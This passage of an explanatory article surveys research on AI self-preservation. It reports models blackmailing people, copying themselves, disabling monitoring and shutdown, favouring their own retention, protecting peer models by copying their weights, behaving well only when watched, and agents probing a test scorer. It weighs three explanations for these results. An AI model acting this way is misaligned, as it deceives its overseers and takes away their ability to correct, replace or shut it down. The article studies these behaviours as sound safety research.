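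The researchers deliberately contrived the experiment, closing off less harmful options and giving the model emails that contained a secret, a victim and a deadline. Thrillers often combine these elements, and the models were trained on many thrillers, so they may have been following a familiar plot. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use of its own or other companies' models.

Tests by Apollo Research, which OpenAI published alongside the system card for its o1 model in December 2024, found much lower rates. o1 had a strongly worded goal and came across messages suggesting its developers would soon replace it. According to Chin, it tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of tests, and tried to disable its monitoring in about 5%. When the researchers removed the strong wording, attempts to disable oversight fell below 1%. Apollo presented these as tests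 of whether o1 *could* scheme, so the rates are a poor guide to how often it would do so in normal use.

Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. They found that without such language, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing, and that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

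Developers can also reduce the behaviour through training. In a May 2026 follow-up, Anthropic trained Claude on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Chin reports that this cut the blackmail rate in Anthropic's test from 65% to 19%, and that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test.

Anthropic later found four other kinds of misconduct in its tests, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin therefore suspects that the motive to survive is still there and will come out in other ways. But helping someone else commit fraud does nothing to keep a model running. The findings show that training against one fault can leave others in place, which is worrying, but they aren't evidence of a hidden wish to survive. A score near zero is also less reassuring on a test this famous, since a model may recognise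 it.

### Would a model recommend its own replacement?

Asking a model whether it wants to survive is not very informative, because developers train models to deny it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether models judged the same case differently depending on their role in it. They made up 1,000 cases in which a company could replace an AI system with one that scored up to five percentage points better on standard tests. Each of 23 models judged every case twice with the same test scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement.

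Migliarini and colleagues counted a case as self-preservation if the model chose to keep the old system when it played the old system, and chose to switch when it played the new one. By this measure, 13 of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. A version of Grok 4 reached 77.7%, GPT-5.2 61.3% and GPT-5.1 20.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%. A model that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, but it would also choose the other system in both roles 25% of the time. They say this happened extremely rarely, so the models weren't just guessing.

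The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two points better. Models playing the old system often cited the cost and risk of switching, but dismissed the same concerns when they played the new one. Some caution about a small gain is reasonable, and models acting as outsiders in the same cases also tended to keep the old system when the gap was small, but they shifted to the new one as the gap grew.

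Migliarini and colleagues read the results as support for instrumental convergence, but the case for that is weaker than it looks because the models defended whichever system the prompt called "you". An AI that cared only about the company's results would give the same answer in both roles. One that cared about its own existence would have no stake in either answer, since neither of the invented systems was the model itself. A simpler explanation is that the models argued for the side the prompt assigned them.

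A second experiment used the models' real names and published test results, which made it closer to their real situations. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with weaker results. Its rate in the main test may therefore be low because it gives in too easily, not because it weighs the evidence.

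The researchers also added a sentence to the prompts of two versions of Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model. One version answers directly, while the other reasons at length first.

| Added to the prompt | Direct version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
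| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's baseline rate varied by about 15 points between runs, so its smaller changes may be noise, but a direct instruction had the largest effect on both versions. Rates were lower for a fine-tuned successor. We'd expect this of an agent that cared about its goal, since such a successor would probably share it, but loyalty to the model family could also explain it.

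### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California, reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to save *another* model from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to. Each model had a routine job, such as grading the other model's work or tidying up files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The model learned from company records how well the two had worked together.

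Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. In up to 97% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro copied such a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to another server. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly rather than acting in secret. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained none of the goal-stressing language that Google DeepMind had blamed for earlier results.

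The presence of another model also affected self-protection. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in an average of 31% of trials when it had information about another model, and in 1% when it didn't. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash raised the concern that the other model would "lose its partner".

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, confirmed that they protected peer models, and did so more often after a good working relationship. It couldn't confirm the size of the effect. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but the rate for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team ran Gemini 3 Flash again, their results had also changed, possibly because Google had updated the model.

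The replicators then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across the four models they tested, humans got about as much protection as AIs, so solidarity among AIs is an unlikely explanation. The models seem to avoid getting any colleague into trouble, human or AI.

In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected fellow models more than larger ones did. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. Later stages of training barely changed the total amount of misconduct in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, but did change its form. The model copied weights less often, but became more likely to behave well only when it believed it was being watched.

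### Three explanations

One explanation is that models protect themselves so they can finish their current task, which is the means-end reasoning in the paperclip argument. This fits the maths test well, where models stopped resisting once they had handed in their answers, and it also fits the effect of stressing the goal. It explains much less well why a model would save another model, since in Potter's study the rescue did not help with the task and often ruined it. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, an online essay, notes that models in Anthropic's study sometimes used blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them.

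If means-end reasoning causes self-protective behaviour, training that rewards success should strengthen it. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Migliarini and colleagues' results offer little support for the idea. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, showed less than half the bias of the direct version. But reasoning models are better at detecting that they are being tested, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

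A second possibility is imitation. People plead for their lives, cover for their friends and argue for their own side, and AIs in fiction usually resist being shut down. A model that has learned from such text may continue a scene in the usual way. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, gives this as a possible reason for what Potter's team saw. Imitation would explain why models protected human colleagues and changed sides when their roles changed. It explains less well why some models calmly complied after learning that they would be wiped, since film characters rarely do that. Chin also reports that Claude blackmailed people much more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real, which would be odd if it were knowingly acting out a story.

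The third explanation is ambiguous instructions, where the model has two conflicting orders and picks the wrong one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda make a convincing case for this in the maths test, and the online essay extends it to Anthropic's blackmail experiments. The explanation is weaker there, because "do not blackmail" isn't ambiguous and some models did so anyway. It also fails to explain most of what the replicators saw in Kimi K2.5. When that model broke the rules to protect a colleague, it nearly always recognised in its reasoning that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification. However, another AI model sorted those transcripts and may have made mistakes.

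These explanations can all be true at once, of different experiments or even of the same run. A model may reason from means to ends because people do so in the text it learned from. Some experiments could still separate them:

| Experiment | Means-end reasoning | Imitation | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down after it finishes | No resistance | Some resistance | No resistance |
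| Promise that another copy will finish the task | Less resistance | Little change | Little change |
| Make the task far more valuable, with clear instructions to allow shutdown | More resistance | Depends on the story | No resistance |
| Remove stories about AIs that fight for survival from the training text | Little change | Less resistance | Little change |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the first of these experiments, and the result is evidence against imitation, at least for that task. Anthropic did something close to the last one when it used stories about well-behaved AIs. But it combined the stories with examples of safety principles, which might have changed Claude's values as well as which characters it copied. The second and third experiments would be the most useful, because they vary only the parts of the scene that matter to a maximiser.

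Song says that whatever the cause, the practical lesson is to monitor what models think and do. That is true for a company using them today, because a model that disables its off switch while playing a role has still disabled it. But the cause matters a great deal for predicting how more capable systems will behave. If models resist shutdown because their instructions are ambiguous, clearer instructions would fix the problem. If they are imitating their training text, better text might fix it. If they reason that staying on helps them achieve their goals, that reasoning would probably become more effective as they got better at planning.

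### Outside the experiments

There is little evidence from ordinary use about whether AI systems protect themselves. Rogelberg reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases, about one in 260 transcripts, in which a system acted against its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. That category is much broader than self-protection, so attempts to avoid shutdown must be rarer, perhaps far rarer.

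The most serious incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, doesn't seem to have been about survival either. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer in their test worked. The incident is therefore evidence that AIs will break rules in pursuit of a task, but not that they will break them to stay switched on.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or early 2026, and their developers have since released more capable ones, whose rates may be higher or lower. GPT-5.2's bias was three times GPT-5.1's in the replacement test, while newer Claude models almost never blackmailed anyone.

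None of these experiments tests the other incentive in the paperclip argument, which is to become more capable. Models have copied weights and disabled off switches unasked, but these studies gave them no opportunity to improve themselves unasked. For a fair test, researchers could give a model a long, ordinary job and a safe way to get better at it, without suggesting that the model use it. If the model improved itself for instrumental reasons, it should do so more often on long jobs than on short ones.
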